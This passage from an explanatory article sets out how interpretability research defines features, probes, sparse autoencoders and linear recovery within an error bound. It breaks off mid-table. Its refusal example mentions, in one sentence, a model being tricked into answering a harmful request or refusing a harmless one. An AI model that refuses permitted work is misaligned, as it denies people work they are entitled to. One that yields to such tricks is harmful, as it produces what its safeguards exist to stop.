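# Formal definitions of features and probes in neural network interpretability

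## Activations, features and probes in brief

Interpretability is the study of what neural networks learn and how they produce their outputs. Engineers choose the training procedure, but training sets the network's internal numbers, and nobody has a list of what those numbers represent. Much of the field's work therefore consists of claims about them. A typical claim is that a language model represents a *feature* of its input text, such as whether the text is about dogs, and that a *probe*, a small classifier trained on the model's internal numbers, can detect that feature. Researchers used both words for years without exact definitions, and the current definitions do not all agree.

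### From a text to a vector

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Most current models are transformers, a design whose computation Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, lay out as a long series of additions. The model first swaps each token for a list of *d* numbers, the token's embedding. These lists then pass through a stack of layers, and every layer adds two things to them. An attention module adds information from other positions in the text, so that the list standing at the word "bank" can come to reflect a river from earlier in the sentence. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) then works on each position separately: it multiplies the list by a matrix, applies a simple non-linear function to every entry of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix. If hₖ stands for the lists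 after layer k, then, leaving out a rescaling step,

hₖ = hₖ₋₁ + Attnₖ(hₖ₋₁) + MLPₖ(hₖ₋₁ + Attnₖ(hₖ₋₁)).

The lists after layer k are the embeddings plus everything that layers 1 to k added. Interpretability researchers call this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the list at the final position into a probability for every possible next token.

A researcher picks a layer and a token position (often the last), runs a text ℓ through the network and records the *d* numbers there as the activation vector f(ℓ). In large models, *d* is typically in the thousands. The same procedure works for any text, so f assigns a vector to every member of L, the set of token sequences the model can take as input.

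Nearly everything that researchers do with activation vectors involves inner products. The inner product of two vectors multiplies them entry by entry and adds the results. Suppose a layer has two neurons, so that *d* = 2, and b = (0.6, 0.8) is a fixed vector of length 1. The inner product of b with the activation vector (3, 4) is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. The vectors (5, 0) and (4, −3) are as long as (3, 4), but their inner products with b are 3 and 0. The inner product with a vector of length 1 measures how far the activation vector extends in that direction. The vector (3, 4) extends fully in the direction of b because it points the same way, (5, 0) extends partly, and (4, −3) does not extend in that direction at all because it is at right angles to b. The inner product of b with a sum of vectors is the sum of their inner products with b, so adding a vector at right angles to b leaves the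 result unchanged. For example, the sum of (3, 4) and (4, −3) is (7, 1), and its inner product with b is 4.2 + 0.8 = 5, the same as for (3, 4) alone.

### Where the ideas came from

The first evidence that directions could carry meaning came from word vectors, which are simpler than activation vectors because each word has one fixed vector, whatever sentence it appears in. In *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013), Mikolov and colleagues described the best-known case: the vector for "King", minus the vector for "Man", plus the vector for "Woman", is closest to the vector for "Queen". *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (2013) reported that Madrid minus Spain plus France is closest to Paris. In the first example, the step from "man" to "king" is nearly the same vector as the step from "woman" to "queen", so a single vector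 can represent royalty in both pairs. These relationships emerged even though the vectors were trained only to help predict nearby words.

The pattern is less general than the famous examples suggest. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) note in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that GloVe, a later set of word vectors, had a reported accuracy of 75% on analogy tests of this type, but fell below 30% on a larger collection of analogies.

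Probes have a separate history, which Barez and colleagues trace to work on language from about 2015, when researchers began to train classifiers on a network's activations to see whether they could extract syntactic categories or sentence length. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, gave a general account of the method and called the classifiers "probes", comparing them to thermometers placed at many points in the same body. They worked with networks that classify images. At each layer, they multiplied the activation vector by a matrix, added constants, and turned the results into probabilities for the image classes. They trained only the matrix and the constants, and blocked any training signal from reaching the network.

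On ResNet-50, an image network with 16 successive blocks, the linear probe's error on fresh images was 94% after the first block and 31% after the last. It fell at almost every step in between, rising only once, by one percentage point. A later layer computes its activations from the earlier ones, so it cannot contain more information about the image than they do. Alain and Bengio therefore interpret the falling error as a sign that the information is in a format the probe can use more easily. Similarly, a printout of a photograph's raw bytes contains the same information as the photograph, but a person can recognise a lion far more easily in the photograph. They also found that in an untrained network for recognising handwritten digits, with random weights throughout, the early layers reduced the probe's error from 8% to 2%, so a drop in error does not by itself show that the network has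 learned a more useful format.

Alain and Bengio mostly trained their probes to predict the classes the network was learning to predict, but they pointed out that a probe could equally target any other factor. Later work on language models probed for other factors, such as the sentiment of a text or the state of a board game. For a single factor, the linear probe reduces to one inner product, plus a constant in some versions.

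*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) claimed that features are the fundamental units of neural networks and that they correspond to directions, meaning linear combinations of the neurons in a layer. Olah and colleagues looked beyond single neurons because, although some neurons in the image network they studied were easy to interpret, one responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Most later work cites the version in *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), which is that networks represent features of the input as directions in activation space. If two features have the values z₁ and z₂ on some text, the activation vector is z₁a₁ + z₂a₂, where a₁ and a₂ are fixed vectors, one for each feature.

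In the two-neuron example, suppose that "about dogs" has the vector (0.6, 0.8) and "is a question" has (0.8, −0.6). A question about dogs, with both values equal to 1, produces (1.4, 0.2). The inner product with the dog vector is 0.84 + 0.16 = 1, the correct value for "about dogs". The "is a question" feature does not affect the result because the two vectors are at right angles. A plane has no room for a third vector at right angles to both, so when a network stores more features than it has neurons (*superposition*), their vectors cannot all be at right angles to each other.

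Elhage and colleagues specified that only the step from the features' values to the activation vector is linear. The features themselves are almost certainly non-linear functions of the text, since no weighted sum over tokens can detect a question or a sarcastic review.

The claim soon became known as the linear representation hypothesis. Lee and colleagues found the phrase in only five papers up to the end of 2022, the earliest of which was a 1976 study of how people picture numbers along a line. They counted 11 new papers in 2023, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025. However, some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which no single direction captures. Barez and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis is a useful approximation in some settings but not a universal law.

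### Sparse autoencoders and steering

A probe needs labels, so someone has to decide in advance to look for, say, dogs. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) searches for directions without labels. An autoencoder is a small network that learns to reproduce its own input, normally through a narrow middle layer that forces it to compress (*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, 2026). In an SAE the middle layer is wide, but only a few of its units may be active at once. The encoder computes a number cᵢ(x) for each unit i from an activation vector x by taking an inner product, adding a constant and setting negative results to zero. The decoder then rebuilds the vector as x ≈ b₀ + c₁(x)d₁ + c₂(x)d₂ + …, where b₀ and the dᵢ are fixed vectors learned in training. Training lowers the squared error of the rebuilt vector together with a penalty on the sum of the cᵢ, and the penalty keeps most of the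 cᵢ at zero. The units are called *latents*. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes a latent's number as how much of it an input uses, and its decoder vector as what it represents. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) applied the method to a layer of 512 neurons, training on 8 billion activation vectors, and their largest SAE had 131,072 latents. *DECODE* (2026) gives the usual size as 16,384 to 262,144 latents, which is too many for anyone to inspect by hand.

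Researchers can also use directions to intervene in a model. In *steering*, a researcher adds a multiple of a fixed vector to the activations while the model runs. Lee and colleagues cite the example of a latent in Claude 3 Sonnet that, when used for steering, turned the model's text towards the Golden Gate Bridge.

### Three meanings of "feature"

The word "feature" now has at least three common uses. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, mean a property of the text, such as being a question, having positive sentiment or needing a number next. Its value depends only on the text, not on any language model. Bricken and colleagues, when they introduce their method, call directions in activation space features. *DECODE* applies the word to each unit of an SAE. (Alain and Bengio earlier used it for all the activations of a layer.) *Causality is Key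 for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists neurons, directions and SAE units among the current senses and finds that all are internal parts of a model that a researcher can intervene on. The sense used by Garg and colleagues does not fit this description, because a property of the text is not part of a model.

Using "feature" loosely does little harm when the property, the direction and the latent all correspond. Often they don't, and then a sentence can be true in one sense and false in another. "These two features are at right angles" makes sense for directions but is meaningless for properties of a text. "The feature disappeared when we trained again" can be true of a latent, since *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) reports interpretable latents that are missing from an SAE trained from another random starting point. It is false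 of a property of a text, because retraining an SAE doesn't change the text.

A toy experiment in *A is for Absorption* (2024) shows that a feature can be present in one sense and absent in another. The experiment used four artificial features, one of which (here called "dog") could occur only together with another ("animal"). After training, one latent's decoder vector had exactly the direction of "animal", but its encoder left it inactive whenever "dog" was present. A second latent was active for "dog", and its decoder vector was the sum of both directions. For a text about a dog, "the animal feature is present" is therefore true of the text and of the activation vector, which includes the animal direction, but false of the animal latent, whose value is zero. An analyst who looked only at decoder vectors would call that latent a perfect match for "animal", but a search for texts about animals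 that relied on it would miss every text about a dog. More data would not fix this, because the paper proves that the arrangement lowers the SAE's loss in such a hierarchy. For this reason, *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) uses a separate word, "latent", for something the SAE has learned, which need not be a feature of the data.

Even when "feature" refers only to properties of the input, small differences in the choice of property can reverse a result. Lee and colleagues recount an example involving a small language model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white stone were only 62 to 75% accurate, which might have suggested that the network did not represent the board linearly. Probes for whether the stone belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99%. Both sets of probes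 used the same network and board positions, and a stone's colour follows from its ownership once one knows whose turn it is. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of linear representation is not well defined unless it specifies the model, the location in the model, the feature and the data.

Two questions remain. The first is how closely a probe's output must match a feature's value, and on which inputs, for the probe to count as recovering the feature. A claim of recovery has to state both, because the match is almost never exact and nobody can test the probe on every possible text. The second question is what features are. Bricken and colleagues asked whether models are in some fundamental sense composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. They took no side, although similar latents in different models suggested to them that features have some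 existence beyond any one model. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that a fixed stock of features may underlie a language model's representations, and that SAEs of different sizes recover overlapping parts of it. If so, features might belong to the world that the texts describe, and any good network would come to represent the same ones. They might instead belong to the particular model and its training run, or to the analyst who picked the labels and the size of the SAE.

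## A feature as a function of the input

Garg and colleagues use "feature" for a property of the text and define it as a function z from L to the real numbers. Every text ℓ has one value, z(ℓ), whichever model processes it. The value is 1 or 0 for a yes/no feature such as "is a question", and can be anywhere in a range for a graded feature such as how positive a review is.

A feature is a function in the mathematical sense, meaning that it assigns a number to every text, whether or not anyone knows how to compute that number. Two descriptions define the same feature if they give the same value on every text, however they are worded. For example, "has an even number of tokens" and "divides into two halves with the same number of tokens" are the same feature. "Mentions a dog" and "is about dogs" usually agree, but they are different features because they differ on at least one text, such as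 a crime story in which a dog barks once. The colour and the ownership of an Othello stone are likewise different features.

### What the definition offers and what it lets in

The feature z is a function of the input alone, so a researcher can define it before examining any model. She can label a thousand texts by hand and use the same labels for every layer, model and training run. A probe's output can be wrong, because z gives the correct value for each text. If she instead defined the dog feature as whatever a certain direction in the network measures, that direction would measure the feature correctly by definition.

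Under this definition, a feature must also have a value for every input. A text about wolves needs a value for "is about dogs", and two people who label it differently have chosen different functions. Some familiar properties do not qualify as features, such as the writer's intention. The message "Great job" can be sincere or sarcastic, so no function of the text can return which one the writer meant. At best, a function can return how likely sarcasm is, given the words.

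Garg and colleagues define a feature as a function of the text, which differs from the definition used in causal representation learning, a field that tries to recover the causes behind data. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) explains that this field assumes a list of true underlying factors c that produce the observation x, here the text, through some unknown process, x = g(c). A factor counts as a feature in Garg and colleagues' sense only if the text determines its value.

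The main drawback of this definition is the number of functions it allows. A set of n texts has 2ⁿ possible yes/no features, since each text can independently have the value 0 or 1. Ten texts have 1,024 possible features, and three hundred have about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens already yields 2.5 billion texts of just two tokens. Nearly all of these functions have no pattern. There are fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ binary strings shorter than n − 10 digits, so fewer than one function in a thousand has a description more than ten digits shorter than the full list of its values.

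Elhage and colleagues had considered this definition in 2022, and their objection does not depend on patternless functions. "Cat" and "car" seem to be two features, while "cat plus car" and "cat minus car" seem to be mixtures of features. All four are functions of the input, so the definition cannot tell them apart. Linear representation does not separate them either. Let u be the sum of the cat and car values and v their difference. Then

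z_cat a_cat + z_car a_car = u (a_cat + a_car)/2 + v (a_cat − a_car)/2,

so any activation vector that is a weighted sum of a cat vector and a car vector is also a weighted sum of a "cat plus car" vector and a "cat minus car" vector.

Sparsity favours the cat and car features over u and v. A text about cats that never mentions cars has one non-zero value in the first description (cat = 1, car = 0) and two in the second (u = 1, v = 1). Garg and colleagues let any function be a feature and then add assumptions about the whole set, chiefly that few features are non-zero on any one text. The permissive definition is therefore less of a problem than it first appears, as long as it is combined with assumptions that help identify the interesting features.

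### Rival definitions

Elhage and colleagues considered two narrower definitions. One restricts features to properties that people can understand. This matches the examples that first led researchers to talk about features, such as curves and dog snouts in images. However, AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein shapes, might rely on a chemical structure that no chemist has recognised. Under this definition, that structure would become a feature only when somebody understood it, even though the program itself had not changed.

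"Toy Models of Superposition" (Elhage et al., 2022) uses a working definition of a feature as a property of the input to which a sufficiently large neural network will reliably dedicate a neuron. Curve detectors appear in many capable image networks, so "contains a curve" is a feature. Where a small network has a neuron that responds to several unrelated things, the hope is that a larger network would give each of them its own neuron. Elhage and colleagues called the definition "slightly circular" and added that it was probably important not to settle on any definition too early. The definition also doesn't specify how large the network must be, what data it must be trained on, or how often such a neuron must appear to count as reliable.

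Their own account of neurons creates a further difficulty for the definition. In some parts of a network, the individual entries of the activation vector have no special status. For example, one can multiply a model's word embeddings by an invertible matrix and build the inverse into the weights that follow. This changes every entry of the embedding but leaves the model's behavior the same. Elhage and colleagues therefore mostly reserve the word "neuron" for layers where something makes the entries special, usually a non-linear function that acts on each entry separately. The residual stream of a transformer is not such a layer, so even when researchers study the residual stream, the definition has to refer to neurons elsewhere in the network.

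Many interpretability researchers instead define features as the computational primitives of the algorithm that the network runs. They compare finding these primitives to decompiling software, where an engineer works back from machine code to the variables and operations of the original program. A network has no original program, so it may not have a single correct list of primitives, and the primitives are hard to find even in small networks. For example, researchers have given three accounts of the same weights, each implying different primitives, in a well-studied network trained to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by a fixed number. Researchers first established, by checking every possible input, that the network's MLP in effect multiplied sines and cosines of the inputs. A later hypothesis was that it computed each product xy as the difference between approximations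 of (x + y)²/4 and (x − y)²/4. Researchers later concluded that it was approximating an integral instead.

In practice, researchers often mean something looser: a noticeable property of the input that the model represents in such a way that altering the representation changes the model's behaviour sensibly. Barez and colleagues give a more formal version, in which the feature is the representation instead of the property. They define a *concept* as a distinct, reusable unit of information identifiable across contexts. "Financial institution" is a concept, even though one needs the rest of the sentence to know whether a given "bank" is an instance of it. A concept need not have a human description. A feature associated with a concept c is then a geometric structure in activation space whose activation predicts the presence or expression of c and is causally relevant to it. Barez and colleagues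 specify the evidence a feature requires but deliberately leave the structure's mathematical form open, so it could be a direction or a curved surface.

Joshi and colleagues remove the conditions altogether. They define a feature as any subspace of the space in which a researcher represents the activations, meaning any line, plane or higher-dimensional flat space through the origin. A researcher needs separate evidence to show that a feature means anything. This definition is as permissive as the function definition, since even a plane contains infinitely many lines through the origin and most of them will be of no interest.

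Theoretical work often avoids the problem by assuming the features. Elhage and colleagues had no true list of features to use in studying superposition, so they made one up. Each input to their toy network was a list of numbers, each of which was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise a random value between 0 and 1. They defined each entry as a feature. In one experiment, the network had to compress 20 features into 5 neurons and then reconstruct the list. This is a legitimate way to study how a network stores known features, but it cannot help us decide what the features of a real language model are.

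### Vehicle and content

Several of these definitions are compatible because they define different things. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) explains this using the standard distinction in philosophy of mind between vehicle and content. A *vehicle* is the internal signal or pattern of activity that serves to carry information, and its *content* is the external condition it represents. In a printed sentence about rain, the ink is the vehicle and the rain is the content. Researchers use "feature" to refer to both vehicles and their contents.

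| Definition | A feature is | Vehicle or content |
|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | any function from texts to numbers | content |
| Elhage and colleagues, interpretable version | a property of the input that people can understand | content |
| Elhage and colleagues, neuron version | a property to which a large enough network reliably dedicates a neuron | content, but only if it would have a vehicle of a certain kind |
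| Computational primitive | a variable or operation in the network's algorithm | vehicle |
| Manipulable property | a noticeable property whose representation researchers can alter to change behaviour | content, but only if it has a vehicle |
| Barez and colleagues | a structure in activation space that predicts a concept and affects behaviour associated with it | vehicle, but only if it has a content |
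| Joshi and colleagues | any subspace | vehicle |

For Williams and colleagues, a content is something that a vehicle represents and that matters to the system's task. A feature as Garg and colleagues define it is only a possible content, because "is about dogs" is a function of the text whether or not any network represents it. Garg and colleagues describe the vehicle separately, using the representation vector that a feature adds to the activations and the probe vector that reads the feature out.

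The two senses are easily merged, as in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024). In a single sentence, the paper describes features as functions that recognise properties of the input and as the fundamental computational units of a network. It then credits earlier work with identifying about twelve million features in Claude 3 Sonnet. That figure counts vehicles, namely the latents of an SAE. It would make no sense as a count of functions, because there are vastly more functions on that model's inputs, and their number does not depend on what the model has learned.

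Distinguishing the senses of "feature" also separates two kinds of research question. Some questions are about content, such as whether language models represent causal facts about the world or only regularities in how words occur together, and whether a chatbot represents anything about its user. Others are about vehicles, such as when a network uses single neurons and when it uses other directions. A third question, which connects content and vehicles, is what makes a given vehicle represent cats rather than dogs, or cats rather than cat-shaped things. Philosophers call an answer to this question a theory of content. The function definition makes the alternatives precise, since "cat" and "cat-shaped thing" are two functions that differ on a text about a cat-shaped cushion. But it doesn't determine which function a particular vehicle represents. That may depend on the inputs that activate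 the vehicle, on its effects on the output, or on both.

### Features with more than one dimension

Some properties are hard to represent with a single number. A place's location, for example, has both a latitude and a longitude. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) define a feature of dimension q as a function from a subset of the possible inputs to lists of q numbers, and call the feature active on that subset. One of their examples, with q = 1, maps each integer token to that integer and is active only on integers. When they write activations as a sum of features, they set each feature to zero wherever it is inactive. This makes the feature a function on all texts, as in the definition of Garg and colleagues, but in the integer example the token "0" and the word "dog" then both have the value zero.

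A multi-dimensional feature adds a matrix times its list of numbers to the activation vector, whereas a one-dimensional feature adds a vector times a single number. A two-dimensional feature therefore has a plane in activation space. The definition needs some restriction, because otherwise anyone could put "is a question" and "is about dogs" into one list and call the result a two-dimensional feature.

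Engels and colleagues restrict the idea with a test of *reducibility*. Take all the inputs on which the feature is active and plot their values as a cloud of points. The feature is reducible if, after some rotation and shift, its coordinates split into two groups, a and b, in one of two ways:

- The groups are statistically independent, so that the joint distribution is p(a, b) = p(a) p(b). Engels and colleagues suggest the latitude and longitude of place names as an example.
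- The cloud is a mixture. On one part of the inputs b is always zero, and the remaining inputs form a separate cloud. They suggest a list with one entry for every breed of dog, in which the entry for the breed in question is 1 and all the others are 0.

A feature that passes neither condition under any rotation and shift is irreducible, and counts as truly multi-dimensional.

To apply the test to the days of the week, suppose that a model places the seven days evenly around a circle. If two coordinates were independent, every value of one would occur with every value of the other, and the points would form a rectangular grid. A straight line crosses a circle at most twice, so a grid on a circle has at most two rows and two columns, or four points. The seven days therefore cannot form a grid, and no rotation makes the two coordinates independent.

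The mixture condition is harder to apply because Engels and colleagues state it for smoothly spread clouds of points. With only seven points, a line through any one of them would already put part of the data at b = 0. Real activations are also noisy and rarely satisfy either condition exactly. For both reasons, the numerical versions of the test are more useful.

The *separability index* is the smallest mutual information between the two groups over all rotations. Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, and it is zero only when they are independent. For seven exact and equally common points on a circle, one for each day of the week, the index is 1.95 bits, out of the 2.81 bits needed to specify the day.

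The *ε-mixture index* is the largest share of the points that a thin band of width set by ε can capture. Engels and colleagues use an ε of 0.1, at which a band captures at most two of the seven days, or 29%. For a list with one entry for each of ten equally common dog breeds, a band around zero in a single entry captures the other nine breeds, or 90%. A high separability index and a low mixture index suggest an irreducible feature.

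Both indices depend on how often each text occurs. Latitude and longitude might be nearly independent in one collection of texts and closely related in another that mentions only the stops on a circular railway. Whether a feature is irreducible therefore depends on the collection, even though the feature's value for a given text does not.

To find such features in real models, Engels and colleagues grouped SAE latents whose decoder vectors pointed in similar directions. Because training penalises active latents, an SAE tends to represent a circle with many decoder vectors spread around it rather than with two, which would require both latents to be active for most points. These many vectors form a group. The researchers rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and examined the resulting clouds of points. In GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, they found the days of the week,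 the months and the years of the twentieth century arranged in order around circles. In the larger Mistral 7B, they found days and months. The cloud for days in GPT-2 had a higher separability index and a lower mixture index than the clouds for typical groups. The researchers also intervened on the circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B while the models did calendar arithmetic, such as working out which day comes four days after Saturday, and found evidence that the models used the circles to compute the answer.

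One-dimensional features could also produce the circle. Seven yes/no features ("is Monday", "is Tuesday" and so on), each with its own vector in the plane, give exactly the same seven points. Elhage and colleagues found a similar arrangement in a toy network, which stored five unrelated features as a pentagon in two dimensions. Three findings support a single two-dimensional feature and are left unexplained by the seven-feature description: the days are in calendar order, the models use the circle for arithmetic, and the representation in Mistral 7B reflects time as continuous. Engels and colleagues accept that their circles are linear in the sense that each lies in a flat, low-dimensional part of activation space, but they claim that this part has more than one dimension.

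### A red triangle, a token position and a refusal

"Mentions a red triangle" is a function of the text, so it is a feature under Garg and colleagues' definition. The features "mentions something red" and "mentions a triangle" do not determine its value, because both have the value 1 for "a red circle and a blue triangle", which contains no red triangle. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) describes the corresponding problem for activations. If a network only adds up the vectors for everything it detects, a duck on top of a capybara produces the same sum as a capybara on top of a duck. Likewise, a red circle with a blue triangle produces the same sum as a blue circle with a red triangle.

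To represent the distinction, a network has to store more information, and the number of features depends on how it does so. Wattenberg and Viégas discuss several mechanisms, most of them hypothetical. One multiplies the first object's property vectors by a matrix A and the second object's by a matrix B. Every property then has two vectors, one for each object, so "red" is one content with two vehicles. Another gives each pair of properties its own vector, so m properties produce up to m² vectors, or up to a million for 1,000 properties.

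Under the neuron version of Elhage and colleagues' definition, it is unclear whether "red triangle" is a feature or a mixture of two, because the definition refers to a "sufficiently large" network without specifying the size. A network with a few thousand neurons has too few to dedicate one to most pairs of properties, but a much larger network might have enough. Under Barez and colleagues' definition, the answer depends on the particular model. "Red triangle" is a feature only if some structure in that model's activations predicts red triangles and affects how the model handles them.

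Token position raises a different problem, because it is a property of a token within a text, not of the text as a whole. If the researcher always records activations at the last token, its position equals the number of tokens in the text, which is a function from L to numbers. If she records them at other tokens, the input is a pair consisting of a text and a place in it. In models such as GPT-2, where each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, she can treat everything up to and including the chosen token as the text, and the definition applies again.

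The feature still depends on how a model divides text into tokens. Two models with different vocabularies can count different numbers of tokens in the same sentence, so "the position is 12" is not the same property of the sentence for both. This fits poorly with the account of Williams and colleagues, who require the content to be a condition external to the system. The vehicle is well known in GPT-2, which adds a learned vector for each position to its token embeddings. Engels and colleagues cite earlier work that found these vectors arranged in a helix. Wattenberg and Viégas describe a possible mechanism by which a network could also use position vectors as pointers, attaching one token's position vector to another token to record that the two are related. Such a vector still varies with the text, but its role in the computation is to link tokens, which a list of properties of the input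 would omit.

"This model will refuse" is the hardest of the three. Let M be a model with fixed weights, and let z_M(ℓ) be 1 if M refuses the request in ℓ and 0 if it complies. If M chooses its words at random, z_M(ℓ) can be the probability of refusal. Once M is fixed, the value depends only on the text, so z_M is a feature under the definition. But the phrase "this model will refuse" doesn't specify a feature until a model is named. Another model M′ has a different function z_M′, and further training of M changes which function the phrase refers to. "Is a harmful request" can be defined without naming a model. It agrees with z_M on most requests, but they differ when a user tricks M into answering a harmful request or when M refuses a harmless one.

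Features can also be about a model's own output. Elhage and colleagues wanted the word to cover "action" neurons, which help to produce particular words. Refusal is one of the behaviours that interpretability researchers study most, and Joshi and colleagues use it to illustrate how claims go beyond the evidence. If activations at some layer predict refusal, that supports the claim that refusal is decodable there, but not that the model represents refusal there. If replacing the activations changes how often the model refuses, a researcher can make a claim about the effect of that replacement under the tested conditions, but can't yet claim to have found *the* refusal mechanism. Under the definition of Barez and colleagues, prediction and causal effect together are enough for a refusal feature. They caution that a direction that steers refusal may be only one of several structures involved.

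The function definition causes the same problem well beyond refusal. The activation of any single neuron and the value of any SAE latent are also functions of the text, so both are features in Garg and colleagues' sense. A linear probe recovers the neuron's activation without error by reading one entry of the activation vector. Garg and colleagues remark that features can exist independently of any language model, which is plausible for "is a question" but strange for "the activation of neuron 1,305 in layer 6 of GPT-2". Admitting only functions that one can describe without mentioning a model would not exclude z_M, because the wording of a description is not part of a function. One could in principle write out z_M as a table of texts and numbers in which no model appears. A rule that excludes z_M would therefore have to govern how researchers select functions.

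## Recovering a feature within an error bound

A probe for a feature z is a function g that takes only the activation vector f(ℓ) of a text ℓ and returns a number. Garg and colleagues say that g (ε, S)-recovers z if

|g(f(ℓ)) − z(ℓ)| < ε for every text ℓ in S,

where ε is a positive number and S is a set of texts. Suppose that z is "is about dogs" and that S contains three texts with the values 1, 1 and 0. If the probe returns 0.93, 1.04 and 0.06, its errors are 0.07, 0.04 and 0.06. It therefore recovers the feature for ε = 0.1 but not for ε = 0.05.

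The definition does not limit how complicated g may be, so g can be a lookup table. If every text in S has a different activation vector, then for any feature, including the patternless ones, some g returns the correct value on every text in S. If two texts share an activation vector, the probe gives the same answer for both, and that answer can be within ε of both feature values only if the values are less than 2ε apart. With unrestricted probes, recovery therefore tests only whether the network gives different vectors to texts that the feature distinguishes.

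### The set of texts

A probe that recovers a feature on S also recovers it on every smaller set inside S, so the strength of a claim of recovery depends on how varied S is. If S contains only texts about dogs, the constant probe g = 1 has no error. If S contains texts about dogs and cake recipes, a probe that responds to animals in general will succeed. Adding texts about wolves and cats would reveal that probe's errors, and adding texts about hot dogs would reveal the errors of a probe that responds to the word "dog".

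The condition requires one probe to work for every text in S, so a single text with an error of ε or more refutes the claim. In an experiment, a researcher can only verify the condition on the texts she tests. If a probe stays within ε on 1,000 texts picked at random from some source, she can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than 0.3% of the texts from that source. If the source contains a billion texts, the probe could still fail on almost three million of them.

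Theoretical work can specify S by a rule instead. Garg and colleagues generally take S to be the k-sparse inputs, on which at most k features are non-zero, and let the values range from −1 to 1. Their theorems cover every list of values that satisfies this rule, including combinations that no text has, such as "contains no verbs" together with "is a Shakespeare sonnet". In that respect, the condition is stricter than a language model needs. But it places no requirement on texts with more than k non-zero features, and nobody knows what k should be for real text.

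### The size of the error

The number ε means little without the feature's scale. If z is the latitude of a place in degrees, an error of 1 is small, but if z is in radians, an error of 1 is about 57 degrees, or about a third of the range from pole to pole. Multiplying both the feature and the probe's output by a constant multiplies the errors by the same constant.

One way to judge ε is to compare it with the error of a probe that ignores the activations. The best constant probe returns the midpoint of the feature's range, and its largest error is half the range. For a yes/no feature, this probe always returns ½ and is off by exactly ½ on every text. It succeeds for any ε above ½, so recovery within such an ε is trivial. If ε is ½ or less, a successful probe's output is above ½ whenever the feature is present and below ½ whenever it is absent, so a threshold at ½ classifies every text in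 S correctly.

Even an ε well below ½ can be too large to support some claims. Suppose that two neurons hold the yes/no features z₁ and z₂ exactly, and a researcher wants to know whether the layer also represents "z₁ AND z₂", which is 1 only if both are 1. The probe (z₁ + z₂)/2 − ¼ returns −¼ if neither feature is present, ¼ if one is and ¾ if both are. Its error is ¼ in each case, so it recovers the AND for any ε above ¼, although no part of the network has combined the two features. Recovering the AND within an ε of 0.3 would therefore not show that the network had computed it.

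No probe of this kind does better than the constant ½ for "exactly one of z₁ and z₂". Its outputs for "neither" and "both" always add up to the same total as its outputs for "only z₁" and "only z₂", but the correct totals are 0 and 2. *Compressed Computation* (2025), which studies a toy network that computes many ANDs at once, extends this concern to larger combinations. If a network stores sparse yes/no features in superposition along sufficiently random directions, a linear probe can read out any circuit of logical operations on them, "subject to a certain amount of error". Whether such a circuit counts as present therefore depends on how much error the researcher allows.

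### Linear probes, with and without a constant

Garg and colleagues call a probe g linear if g(x) = ⟨b, x⟩, the inner product of the activation vector x with a fixed probe vector b. An affine probe adds a constant c, so g(x) = ⟨b, x⟩ + c. Restricting probes to either kind rules out lookup tables. Both kinds compute what one neuron in the next layer could compute before applying its non-linear function.

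The constant can matter a lot for a single feature. Suppose a neuron has the value 5 when a yes/no feature is absent and 6 when it is present. The affine probe x − 5 recovers the feature exactly. Without a constant, the best probe is x/11, which returns about 0.45 and 0.55, barely better than always returning ½. If the layer contains another neuron that always has the same non-zero value, a probe without a constant can do just as well as the affine probe, because it can use that neuron as its constant.

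Applying an increasing function to the output of an affine probe does not help it classify. If the function's output is positive exactly when the feature is present, then the inner product alone is higher for every text with the feature than for any text without it. Garg and colleagues use this observation to extend their results about how many features a layer can hold, so that they also cover probes with a constant and an increasing function.

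### Separable, recoverable or right on average

In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) compare three definitions of what it means for a layer to represent yes/no features linearly. They wanted a definition that would let them reason about what later layers can compute.

*Linear separability*, which they also call weak linear representation, requires a vector r whose inner product with the activations is higher for every text with the feature than for every text without it. A flat boundary then divides the two groups of activation vectors. The definition doesn't specify how far apart the groups must be.

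In an *ε-linear representation* of features z₁, …, zₘ, each feature has an affine probe whose output is within ε of the feature's value on every input. This is (ε, S)-recovery by affine probes, where S is the set of all inputs under consideration.

In a *ReLU-linear representation*, an affine probe estimates each feature, and the function ReLU replaces any negative estimate with zero. The errors for all m features form a vector, and the average length of this vector over the inputs must be below ε. For example, if the errors on one text are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2, the length is √(0.01 + 0.04 + 0.04) = 0.3. Hänni and colleagues attribute this approach to the toy-model work of Elhage and colleagues and the SAE work of Bricken and colleagues.

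A single neuron illustrates the difference between separability and recovery within ε. Suppose that its value is 0 or 0.49 on texts without the feature, and 0.51 or 1 on texts with it. A threshold at 0.5 classifies every text correctly, so the feature is linearly separable. An affine probe has to draw a straight line through the four cases, however, and a line that rises steeply between 0.49 and 0.51 overshoots at 0 and 1. The best compromise has a slope of about 1.96:

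| Neuron's value | Correct value | Output of 1.96x − 0.48 | Error |
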